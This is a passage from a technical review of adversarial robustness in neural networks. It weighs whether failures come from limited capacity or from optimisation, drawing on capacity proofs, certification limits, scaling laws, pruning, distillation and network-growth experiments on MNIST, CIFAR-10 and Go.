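A narrow first layer can exclude robustness no matter how many layers follow. Let one class contain only the origin, and let the other contain the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes. A distance-based classifier is robust here for any ℓ2 budget ε below 1/2. The output of a fully connected first layer with m units depends only on the input's projection onto a subspace of at most m dimensions. Averaged over the d axis points, the squared length of this projection is at most m/d, so at least one axis point has a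 projection of length at most √(m/d). If √(m/d) is at most 2ε, an attacker can move the origin and that axis point by at most ε each so that their projections coincide. The first layer then gives the same output for both, and the later layers cannot distinguish them.

Robustness on these points therefore requires more than 4ε²d units in the first layer. In 2,000 dimensions, the bound is 1,620 units at a budget of ε = 0.45 but only 180 at ε = 0.15. Like the VC bound, it depends strongly on how close the budget is to the limit set by the data.

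The VC dimension does not always show which designs can be robust. Sanyal and colleagues describe data in the plane that cluster around points with whole-number coordinates and are labelled by whether those coordinates have an even or odd sum. If the clusters sit only at points such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) for one class and (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) for the other, a straight line separates the classes. When each cluster is a single point and the row of clusters is infinite, the best line has an ℓ∞ margin of 1/4. A classifier that rounds both coordinates and checks whether their sum is even has a margin of 1/2, although the rounding classifiers have a VC dimension one lower than that of the lines.

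### Robust networks that a method cannot certify

Many other impossibility results concern certificates, which are proofs that a network is robust around a given input. One kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a two-class network returns a single score whose sign gives the label. If the score changes by at most 1 for each unit that the input moves, the margin of a correctly classified input is at least the size of its score. Designers can guarantee this limit on the score's change by restricting the weights of each layer so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs.

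Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that this restriction limits which functions ReLU networks can represent under the ℓ2 norm. If such a network has a score that changes at the full rate of 1 almost everywhere, the score must be linear, so the network cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two layers that can each stretch distances by √2. Scaling both layers down to the permitted size gives |x|/2, which changes at half the full rate.

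The weight limits affect the certificate but do not restrict which decision boundaries a ReLU network can have. Any ReLU network meets the limits once its weights are divided by large enough constants and its biases are rescaled to match. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so this rescaling shrinks all the network's scores by the same factor. The rescaled network is exactly as robust as the original, but its scores, and therefore its guaranteed margins, may be tiny.

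Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a more severe limit for the ℓ∞ norm in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. The limit applies to networks of any depth and width whose weights are limited and whose activations act on one unit at a time. In a simple case, each of the d input coordinates is 0 or 1, and the label is negative if all of them are 0 and positive otherwise. A classifier that compares the largest coordinate with 1/2 has a margin of at least 1/2 at every point.

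We now compare the all-zero input with the d inputs that contain a single 1. For each unit in the network, we add up how much its output differs from its all-zero value over these d inputs. The total is exactly 1 for an input coordinate. It stays at or below 1 in every later layer, because the weights into any unit have absolute values that add up to at most 1 and the activation cannot enlarge a difference. At least one of the d inputs therefore changes the final score by no more than 1/d. The score must have opposite signs on this input and the all-zero input, so at least one of them has a certified margin of at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 coordinates this is about 0.00016, although the rescaled ReLU version of the classifier has a true margin of 1/2.

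Other activations avoid the problem. Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which sorts the outputs of a group of units instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting preserves differences that ReLU would discard and can compute a maximum directly. They proved that GroupSort networks with suitable weight limits can approximate any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Poor certified margins in a norm-limited ReLU network are therefore a reason to change the activation before adding units.

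Interval arithmetic is another way to obtain a certificate. It replaces each input coordinate with a range of possible values and computes a range for every unit in turn. The ranges are often too wide, because the method does not track which units depend on the same input. Take the network a + ReLU(b − a), which computes the larger of a and b, and let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The true maximum is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, because it treats a and ReLU(b − a) as if they could equal 1 at the same time.

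Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement for those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. For every budget below 1, there is a finite set of points, at distance 2 from one another, on which no such network has an interval proof of robustness.

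These results do not rule out interval certificates for deeper networks. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) had already proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with interval limits as close as desired to the true ones. A deep enough network can therefore have an interval certificate whenever the requirement leaves some slack. The theorem does not show that such a network is small or that training would find it.

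Tighter methods replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph. For the same maximum network, the tightest such region for a single unit gives an upper limit of 1.5, closer to the true value of 1 than the interval limit of 2. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable. They also proved that for some simple functions of several variables, including the maximum, no ReLU network can be analysed exactly by any method that relaxes one unit at a time. An inexact analysis can still certify robustness if the scores are far enough from zero. However, tighter certificates bring difficulties in training.

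A failed certificate is weak evidence of insufficient capacity. The best certified networks that Dai and colleagues found had an error of 44% on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0, although the lower bound on any classifier's error was zero in both cases. These errors include inputs on which the network may be robust but the method could not prove it. An exact mixed-integer verifier could separate those inputs from the ones on which the network is not robust, but only for a network small enough to analyse.

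## Varying the size and type of the network

Most of the proofs in the previous section concern idealised networks or worst-case data. For a standard architecture and real photographs, an experimenter can change the network and see whether its robustness changes. In a capacity sweep, the experimenter trains networks of several sizes on the same data and compares their robust errors. If the larger networks are more robust, the smaller ones may lack capacity, or they may just be harder to train.

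### How to run a capacity sweep

The training set, the perturbation budget and the attack stay the same for every network size. It is best to vary width (the number of units or filters in a layer) and depth (the number of layers) separately, because one may not make up for the other. For example, a first layer that is too narrow can make robustness impossible, however deep the network is.

Each network size needs its own search over step size, batch size and length of training. A step size that suits a large network may be poor for a small one, and the small network's failure would then not be evidence of low capacity. Each size also needs several random seeds, since new starting weights alone made Madan and colleagues' robust network fail. The best run matters more than the average one, because T_arch is at most the lowest robust training error that any run reaches. Debenedetti, Wan and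 colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found some of the best-performing methods difficult to reproduce exactly, and concluded that these methods are sensitive to minor changes in the training setup.

The error to plot is T(f), the robust error on training points, because robust test error also includes the finite-data error, which changes with network size too. If a larger network lowers robust training error from 40% to 5% but overfits more, robust test error might stay at 50%, and a plot of test error would not show the improvement.

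Adding width or depth cannot raise T_arch. A wider network can copy a narrower one by giving its extra units no influence on the next layer. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so a deeper network can copy a shallower one by setting the extra blocks' corrections to zero. So if robust training error rises from 10% to 18% as the network grows, at least 8 points of the larger network's error must come from optimisation failure or objective mismatch.

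Falling error is harder to interpret, because a larger network may both have more capacity and be easier to train. If the error reaches zero at some size, networks of that size or larger have enough capacity for the training set. If it levels off above zero, enlarging the network further is unlikely to help, and the most likely causes are the training method or conflicting training points.

### Testing on small subsets

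A test that takes less compute is to keep the network fixed and reduce the training set to 100 or 1,000 points. The number of weight updates should stay the same. With batches of 128, 200 epochs give about 78,000 updates on 50,000 images but only 200 on 100 images.

Suppose the network robustly fits 1,000 points but not all 50,000. The architecture can then represent a robust boundary around those 1,000 points, and the attack, loss and optimiser can together find one at this budget. A programming error that prevents all robust training is therefore unlikely. The network may still fail on the full set because it has too few parameters, because the optimiser needs more time, or because some of the added points conflict.

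One can narrow down the cause by finding the largest subset that the network fits and then changing the training. If longer training raises the limit from 1,000 points to 5,000, insufficient capacity did not cause the limit of 1,000. If the limit barely changes across several training methods but grows with the number of parameters, insufficient capacity becomes a more plausible cause, though it remains unproven. Fitting many separate subsets does not show that the network can fit the full set, because each subset may need different weights.

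If a large network fails on 100 points, the problem is usually in the training. The distance-computing network described earlier needs a few parameters for each coordinate of each stored point. A hundred CIFAR-10 images together have about 307,000 coordinates, so roughly a million parameters are enough in a suitable architecture. If a network with tens of millions of parameters can't fit 100 well-separated images, either the training is at fault or the architecture is unusually restrictive.

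### The first sweeps on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues based their claim about capacity on experiments with networks of different sizes. Their smallest MNIST network had convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers. After four doublings, the network had 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, the size they used for their main MNIST results. This network was 16 times as wide as the smallest and had about 256 times as many weights between its hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained each network on clean images, on FGSM perturbations and on PGD perturbations, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

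Among networks trained against PGD, larger ones reached a lower final adversarial loss. The smallest networks predicted a single class, whereas the MNIST network with 1,024 units kept 89.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random restarts. Larger networks trained only on clean images were also more resistant to FGSM, especially when the perturbations were small.

Mądry and colleagues reasoned that, for a fixed set of perturbations, the value of the min-max problem depends only on the architecture. This is true of the lowest possible loss on given data, but their experiment measured the loss that training reached. They also do not report tuning each network size separately or repeating the sweep with different seeds, so poor training remains a possible explanation for the small networks' results.

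### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the size of the network and the amount of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight wide residual networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise them. A preliminary search guided the choice of step size and batch size, which then varied with the size of the dataset but not with the size of the network.

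For generated images of perfect quality, the fitted relation is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues converted it to robust accuracy with a straight-line fit, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. The two formulas give these approximate predictions:

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
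|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 100 million | 0.78 | 67% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.68 | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100 million | 0.62 | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

A network 53 times as large gains about 7 points, and unlimited size would add only about 5 more.

The formula has no term for optimisation error, so its three terms resemble the capacity, finite-data and unavoidable parts of the error but don't correspond to them. The first term measures the effect of network size, which is larger than the effect of capacity if small networks are also harder to train. The second term includes the effect of longer training, because the networks saw each image only once and more images therefore meant more weight updates. Any optimisation error that neither size nor longer training reduces is part of the constant 0.48.

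The smallest networks had higher loss on large, high-quality datasets than the formula predicted, so Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters with more than 10 million good images. Including them barely changed the fitted values. This underfitting could be due to limited capacity, but it could also occur if small networks needed more careful training.

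A smaller network can be more robust than a larger one trained with the same amount of computation. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for an earlier one with 267 million parameters and the same training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the earlier network had been trained on too few images for its size. Debenedetti and colleagues used scaling laws to find that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training.

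The effect of size can also depend on the training objective. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examines networks that match search queries to documents. With ordinary training, no scaling law described their robustness accurately. After adversarial training, robustness followed a scaling law in both network size and data size. Varying network size with only ordinary training may therefore miss an effect that a suitable objective would reveal.

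Comparing published networks cannot replace a controlled sweep. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image classifiers in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using altered images such as photographs overlaid with geometric masks. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the share of correctly classified images that the networks misclassified after alteration fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points. But the networks differed in architecture and training method, and the larger ones tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). The alterations also had no fixed budget, so the result does not show how large a network must be to reach a given robust error.

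### The predicted ceiling of 90%

The scaling law implies that CIFAR-10 robustness at 8/255 will level off near 90%, however large the networks and datasets become. A second version of the law by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, gives a limit of about 87% under the same conversion. They estimated that, even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

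Bartoldson and colleagues explain the ceiling by arguing that some permitted changes produce invalid images, which no longer show the class on their label. AutoAttack made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, leaving its accuracy at 73.71%. Three members of the research team classified these altered images and got about 64% of them right on average. If they had also been right on the other 7,371, their accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Using these answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the images invalid. Some clearly seemed to show a different class, such as a horse that had come to look like a dog.

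The close match may be partly a coincidence. The study had only three participants, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. Invalid images also account for only 28% of the network's errors, and without them its accuracy would be only 79.49%.

Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the test images, and it withstood their attack on almost all of them at nearly the same budget. Weights can therefore achieve more than 90% on these images. But such a network must sometimes keep the label "horse" for an image that people would call a dog, and it will misclassify any real dogs that look like that image. This makes the 90% ceiling more plausible for new images than for a fixed set, though it is still extrapolated from one training method and one family of architectures.

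### Training points that every network misclassifies

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung examined which training images networks of different sizes fail on. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. The methods were PGD training, TRADES and distillation from four teachers, where a network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. For each run, they kept the weights from the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They called an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

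| Architecture | Misclassified by all 60 networks | Lowest count for a single method | Highest count for a single method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 11,926 | 13,898 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 7,511 | 10,464 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,713 | 9,744 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,579 | 9,682 |

On CIFAR-100, the number of images misclassified by every network also fell, from 14,727 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for mobile devices, to 6,867 for ResNet-18 and 1,652 for WRN-28-10. (The paper gives the same totals for WRN-34-10 on both datasets, so one set is probably a copying error.) Lee and Chung concluded that small architectures cannot represent the features needed to classify these images robustly.

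The differences between training methods weaken this conclusion. The same architecture, WRN-34-10, had a count of 2,579 with one teacher and 9,682 with another. ResNet-18 with its best method had a lower count than WRN-34-10 with its worst. Adding a seventh method could shrink the set of images that all networks get wrong, but not enlarge it. The set is therefore at most an upper estimate of the images that such networks must misclassify because of their architecture.

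The size of this set does not measure T_arch either, because capacity limits how many points a network can get right at the same time. Suppose an architecture could robustly fit any 80% of the training points but no more. Different runs might then fail on different points, leaving none that every network misclassifies, even though T_arch would be 20%.

One of Lee and Chung's own experiments is stronger evidence against a capacity limit. They randomly shuffled the labels of the images that ResNet-18 supposedly could not learn, left the other labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. It reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images. The architecture can therefore fit these images robustly even with meaningless labels, at least against the attack they used. Their distillation results are also evidence against a capacity limit. With one teacher, the test accuracy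 plus the reported gap between training and test accuracy gives a final robust training accuracy of about 95% to 97%. If the student was again ResNet-18, as it appears to have been, it failed on at most about 5% of training images, fewer than the 10% labelled unlearnable.

This apparent contradiction arises because Lee and Chung identified the unlearnable images at the epoch of peak test accuracy, before robust overfitting set in. ResNet-18 had not yet fitted these images but could do so later. "Unlearnable" therefore seems to mean that the network cannot classify the images with features that also work on new images. Their theoretical model assumes such a limit by forcing the small network's weights to ignore one of the two useful features, though the network can still fit the affected points by memorising noise.

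Lee and Chung also argue that faulty data cannot explain the set, because larger networks learn more of it. But some of the images may still be mislabelled or unusual, since networks can memorise wrong labels, as the shuffled images show, and a larger network may do so sooner.

For ResNet-18, the number of images that every network misclassified rose from 38 at a budget of 2/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Varying the budget does not isolate capacity, because a larger budget requires a more demanding boundary and also makes adversarial training harder.

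### Separating capacity from ease of training

Larger networks are often easier to train, which is the main weakness of any capacity sweep. One reason, by Gao and colleagues' theorem, is that a wide enough network has robust weights close to its random starting weights, so training does not have to move the weights far. A steady fall in robust training error with size could therefore mean either that the small networks lacked robust weights or that training failed to find them.

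A robust network of the small size, perhaps obtained by distillation or by cutting down a larger one, would settle the question, as would a proof that none exists. Without either, an experimenter can create a task that the small architecture is certain to be able to solve:

1. Train a small network and keep only the training points that it classifies correctly under a strong attack.
2. Train new networks of the same size on those points alone, starting from new random weights.
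3. Measure their robust error on those points with the same attack.

The original network fits every point in the reduced training set, in the sense that the attack finds no errors there, so T_arch appears to be zero on that set. Any remaining error must come from optimisation failure or objective mismatch. Repeating the second and third steps with larger networks measures how much extra size helps training when capacity is already sufficient. The reduced set is probably easier than the full set because it contains only points that one network fitted, so success on it would not show that the small architecture can fit the remaining points.

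With artificial data, the minimum width a network needs can be known exactly. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres in 500 dimensions, the smallest quadratic network that can classify every point correctly has 500 hidden units. If a sweep over widths first succeeded at 700 units, the failures from 500 to 699 would be optimisation failures, and someone who didn't know the minimum would overestimate the required capacity by 200 units.

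### Changing the type of network

Another option is to change the type of architecture while keeping the data, budget and objective the same. If the new type becomes robust, the old one had either too little capacity or an optimisation problem. If both types fail, a shared cause such as the data or the objective becomes more likely. Weights usually cannot be copied between networks of different types, so even a higher training error in a larger network of another type would not prove optimisation failure. Training settings developed for one type may also not suit the other.

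Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried changing the type of network in programs that play the board game Go. Robustness in Go has no perturbation budget. The adversary plays legal moves, and a program is vulnerable if a generally weak adversary can reliably beat it. Wang and colleagues had found an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. It led KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. KataGo's developer suspected that the cause was the program's convolutional network, which might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups.

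To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, whose layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained a 16-layer version only on games it played against itself. It reached the level of top human players when it searched extensively before each move, and won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games with the same kind of attack, even when the transformer searched twice as much as it needed to reach top human level. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched much less.

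Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability, and considered self-play training a likely remaining explanation. A program that only plays against itself may rarely see the positions the adversary creates, which would be a form of objective mismatch. But both architectures could lack the capacity to judge these positions, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also describe a concurrent study in which a network combining convolutional and transformer layers was more robust to such positions than a convolutional network of similar size, though still vulnerable.

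The evidence is mixed on whether an image classifier's type of architecture affects its robustness. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies that found vision transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks, and several that dispute this.

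## Finding a robust network of the same size by another route

If adversarial training fails on a small network but succeeds on larger ones, the small architecture may have no robust weights, or training may be unable to find them. Finding robust weights for the small architecture by another method rules out the first explanation. That method can use a larger network, more data or far more computation, because the small architecture has enough capacity if robust weights exist for it, however they were found. But the final network must have exactly the small architecture.

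An experimenter can prune a large robust network to the same size, train the small network to imitate a robust one (distillation), add units during training (growth), or choose the weights by hand. If all of these methods fail, a robust network of that size may still exist, just as it may when direct training fails.

### Pruning whole filters

Removing a filter from a convolutional layer leaves an ordinary layer that is one filter narrower. The order of the filters doesn't matter, so any 2 filters out of 16 form a layer that a two-filter network could have had from the start.

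Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, pruned networks in this way. Their smallest MNIST network, called w = 1, is also the smallest in Mądry and colleagues' capacity sweep and has roughly 13,000 parameters. The others are w times as wide, where w is 2, 4, 8 or 16. The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Train a large network adversarially.
2. Make a copy of its weights in which each layer keeps only the permitted number of filters and the rest are zero.
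3. Continue adversarial training with a penalty on the distance between the network's weights and the copy. Update the copy regularly by keeping the filters with the largest weights.
4. Delete the filters that are zero in the copy, and train the remaining ones further.

Pruning removes the same share of filters from every layer, so going from w = 8 to w = 1 gives exactly the shape of the w = 1 network. It uses the same images, attack and budget (0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10) as direct training, but differs in its starting weights, penalty and amount of computation.

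The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD. The CIFAR-10 networks are LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a ResNet-18 with w/16 of the usual width.

| Network | Trained directly | Best result from pruning a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, w = 1 | 11.35% | 92.16% |
| MNIST, w = 2 | 11.35% | 93.93% |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet, w = 1 | 10.00% | 32.41% |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet, w = 2 | 33.29% | 35.55% |
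| CIFAR-10 ResNet, w = 1 | 34.40% | 38.01% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, w = 2 | 42.45% | 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, w = 4 | 44.99% | 47.19% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, w = 8 | 47.28% | 48.00% |

When trained directly, the two small MNIST networks collapsed to 11.35% accuracy, with or without an attack, which is the share of ones among the test digits. A pruned network from Ye and colleagues, with the same shape as the w = 1 network, labels 97.31% of clean images and 92.16% of attacked images correctly. This contradicts their conclusion, which Mądry and colleagues had reached earlier, that the w = 1 network lacks the capacity for strong robustness.

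Objective mismatch is also unlikely to explain the collapse. A network that gives the same scores to every image has an average cross-entropy of at least about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. For the pruned network's adversarial loss to be that high, its loss on the 8% of images it gets wrong would have to average more than 20, which means a typical probability below one in 100 million for the correct label. The pruned weights almost certainly have the lower loss, so direct training failed to minimise its own objective.

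The gains on CIFAR-10 are much smaller. For the ResNet with w = 1, pruning from four sizes gave between 37.78% and 38.01%, so the gain of 3.6 points does not come from picking the best of several pruned networks. The gains of 0.7 points at w = 2 and w = 8 are weak evidence, since the random error from testing on 10,000 images is about half a point for each network. Ye and colleagues also used test images to choose which weights to report.

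### The role of the starting weights

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which comes from research on ordinary training, a pruned network succeeds because of the initial values of its remaining weights. Ye and colleagues tested this by giving small MNIST networks the initial weights of larger ones and then training them directly. The inherited weights were usually not enough. All the w = 1 networks collapsed, as did the w = 2 networks with initial weights from w = 4 and w = 16. The w = 2 network with initial weights from w = 8 reached 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy.

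The w = 1 network does not always collapse under direct training either. Ye and colleagues trained it with every combination of seven weight initialisations and three optimisers, using ten random seeds and 300 epochs for each. Every run collapsed in 19 of the 21 combinations. The other two combinations both used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. With one type of Gaussian initialisation, one of the ten runs succeeded. The average robust accuracy over the ten runs was 19.02%, so if the other nine stayed at 11.35%, the successful run reached about 88%.

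With uniformly distributed initial weights, Adam averaged 78.86% accuracy on clean images and 70.47% under attack. If the failed runs again stayed at 11.35%, the clean average implies that at least eight of the ten runs succeeded. Ye and colleagues describe both combinations as much worse than pruning, but their averages include the collapsed runs. Direct training can therefore produce a robust w = 1 network, and changing only the initial weights makes it succeed often when it had almost always failed.

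### Removing single weights

Many pruning methods remove single weights instead of whole filters. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave each weight of an adversarially trained network an importance score. Gradient descent adjusts all the scores to lower the adversarial loss, while the network uses only the weights with the highest scores. The method then keeps the highest-scoring weights and adjusts them with further adversarial training.

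They applied this to VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 51.9% before pruning and 41.7% after pruning removed 99% of the weights. A network with equally few weights, trained from scratch, reached only 24.6%.

This gap of 17 points doesn't show that a small dense network could be as robust as the pruned one. The pruned network still has up to 512 filters in a layer, each with only a few connections. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input filters times its output filters, so a dense network with the same 153,000 weights would have only about a tenth as many filters per layer. Removing whole filters also reduces robustness more than removing individual weights. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0%, whereas removing 90% of individual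 weights left it at 49.5%.

A fair direct run for a sparse network would use the same sparse pattern, starting from new random weights and holding the removed weights at zero throughout training. The comparison above matches only the number of weights, so the two networks can have different connections.

A dense architecture can be at least as robust as any sparse network pruned from it, because any of its weights can be set to zero. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 from ordinary training, with 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and removed half its weights without changing the others. The pruned network had 43.5% robust accuracy. The dense architecture can therefore reach at least 43.5%, so the original network's 0% is a case of objective mismatch.

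*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 pruning methods and retests those with usable code. Two of the methods remove the same share of filters from every layer. After 90% of the filters were removed from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 37.30% with one method and 28.56% with the other. A poor result from one pruning method therefore does not show how robust the architecture can be.

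The best method in this comparison kept 44.30%, but it can remove more filters from some layers than from others, so a network trained directly for comparison would need the same width in each layer as the pruned network. The benchmark does not include small dense networks trained directly, so it can't reveal optimisation failure on its own.

### Distilling a robust teacher

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) combined distillation with adversarial training. For each image, an attack looks for a perturbation that fools the student, the network being trained. Training then reduces the difference between the student's probabilities on the perturbed image and the teacher's on the clean one.

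The student was MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million parameters, and the largest teacher was a wide residual network with 46.2 million. On CIFAR-10, the student's robust accuracy was 46.90% with direct adversarial training and 50.42% with distillation. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised it from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%.

Both routes used the same student architecture, images, budget and number of epochs, and each took about 41 hours on one processor. Distillation also needed a trained teacher, and it replaced the labels with the teacher's probabilities, which contain extra information, for example that a particular cat looks a little like a dog.

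The teacher can be the same size as the student. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Provided that the attack was strong enough, this proves that the architecture can do better than 44.46% on these test images, though not that direct training failed to fit the training images.

Robust overfitting could explain much of the improvement. The networks trained for 200 epochs on the same schedule as those that overfitted in Rice and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, early stopping alone gave a residual network of similar size a robust accuracy of about 53%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also shows theoretically that, in a two-layer model, a teacher that is confident about points the student cannot learn makes the student memorise noise, while an uncertain teacher suppresses this. A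 better teacher may therefore reduce the finite-data error without changing the optimisation error.

Distillation can also fail because of the choice of teacher. Goldblum and colleagues trained some MobileNetV2 students to match their teachers on clean images only. A ResNet-18 teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a student with 38.21%, but a wide residual teacher with 45.75% produced one with only 5.46%. Both students had the same architecture, so insufficient capacity does not explain the second student's low robustness.

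### Growing the network during training

Growth starts with a network narrower than the target and adds units until it reaches the target shape. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each of the eight residual blocks began with a quarter of its usual internal width and reached full width after ten growth steps. The outgoing weights of new channels started at zero, so these channels did not affect the network's output until training changed those weights.

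They compared growing a network during training with training one of fixed size, with and without an extra loss term that stabilises training by smoothing the loss around the current weights.

| Training | Final parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100% | 51.70% |
| Fixed size, with the stabilising term | 100% | 56.05% |
| Grown in a fixed order to ResNet-18, with the stabilising term | 100% | 56.52% |
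| Grown where a score indicates a need, with the stabilising term | 78.6% | 56.94% |
| Grown where a score indicates a need, without the stabilising term | 74.8% | 53.28% |

Ye, Zhou and colleagues cite the difference between 51.70% and 56.52% as evidence that gradual growth leads to a more robust solution in the same architecture. But the stabilising term alone accounts for 4.35 of those 4.82 points. When both runs use this term and end with the same architecture, growth adds only 0.47 points, which is within the random error of one test set. They report no repeated runs to show whether this difference is reliable.

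The score used in the last two rows favours blocks whose outputs under attack vary in many directions relative to their internal width. These networks finished with different block widths from ResNet-18, so their higher accuracy doesn't show that ResNet-18 has unused capacity. Training networks directly at the same final widths would show whether growth itself helped.

All five networks needed nearly the same number of operations to classify an image. Ye, Zhou and colleagues matched computation in this sense, which does not imply that the networks took the same amount of computation to train. Equal training computation would matter for a claim that growth is more efficient, but not for a claim about capacity.

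### Setting weights by hand

Some tasks are simple enough for an experimenter to choose robust weights without training. One example is classifying points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network. Of its 1,000 hidden units, 500 can each square one input coordinate, with the weights into the other 500 set to zero. The units then sum to the squared length of the input. Subtracting 1.3225, the square of 1.15, gives a score whose decision boundary lies midway between the spheres. Multiplying that score by 100 brings the cross-entropy close to zero without moving the boundary. This route shares only the architecture and the task with direct training, because it uses no training data or optimiser.

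No such formula exists for handwritten digits, but hand-set weights can still test part of a network. Suppose that a pixel x is black at 0 and white at 1, and the budget is 0.3. Two ReLU units can compute

ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3)

The result is 0 whenever x is at most 0.4 and 1 whenever x is at least 0.6. An attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither change affects the result. The first layer of the w = 1 MNIST network has two filters, enough to compute both terms at every pixel, and the next layer can subtract one from the other. This is only a calculation, and it does not cover grey pixels, but it shows that the first layer of even the smallest network can remove most of the perturbation. One could fix these two filters and train the remaining layers to see whether the network becomes robust.

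### Alternative explanations for a gap

A robust network of the same size proves that the capacity is sufficient, however much computation was used to find it, but extra computation can affect the explanation of why direct training failed. If pruning used five times as much computation, the direct run might also have succeeded with five times as many updates, and the remedy would then be longer training rather than pruning. Ye and colleagues partly allowed for this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the training time of direct runs whose loss was still falling. On MNIST, most w = 1 networks stayed collapsed even after 300 epochs.

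When networks are compared on test error, a student may be more robust because its teacher was trained on additional photographs and passed on knowledge that the student's own training set lacks, which reduces the student's finite-data error. Sparse networks can also have a smaller finite-data error. On SVHN, Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of a wide residual network, and robust test accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.8%. They attribute such rises to better generalisation, so the dense network's lower test accuracy need not mean that it fitted the training set badly.

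Nearly all the accuracies above were measured on test images, but optimisation error is defined on training images. The difference matters little for the collapsed MNIST networks, which fail on almost 90% of the digits in either set. It could change the conclusion for gaps of a few percentage points on CIFAR-10.

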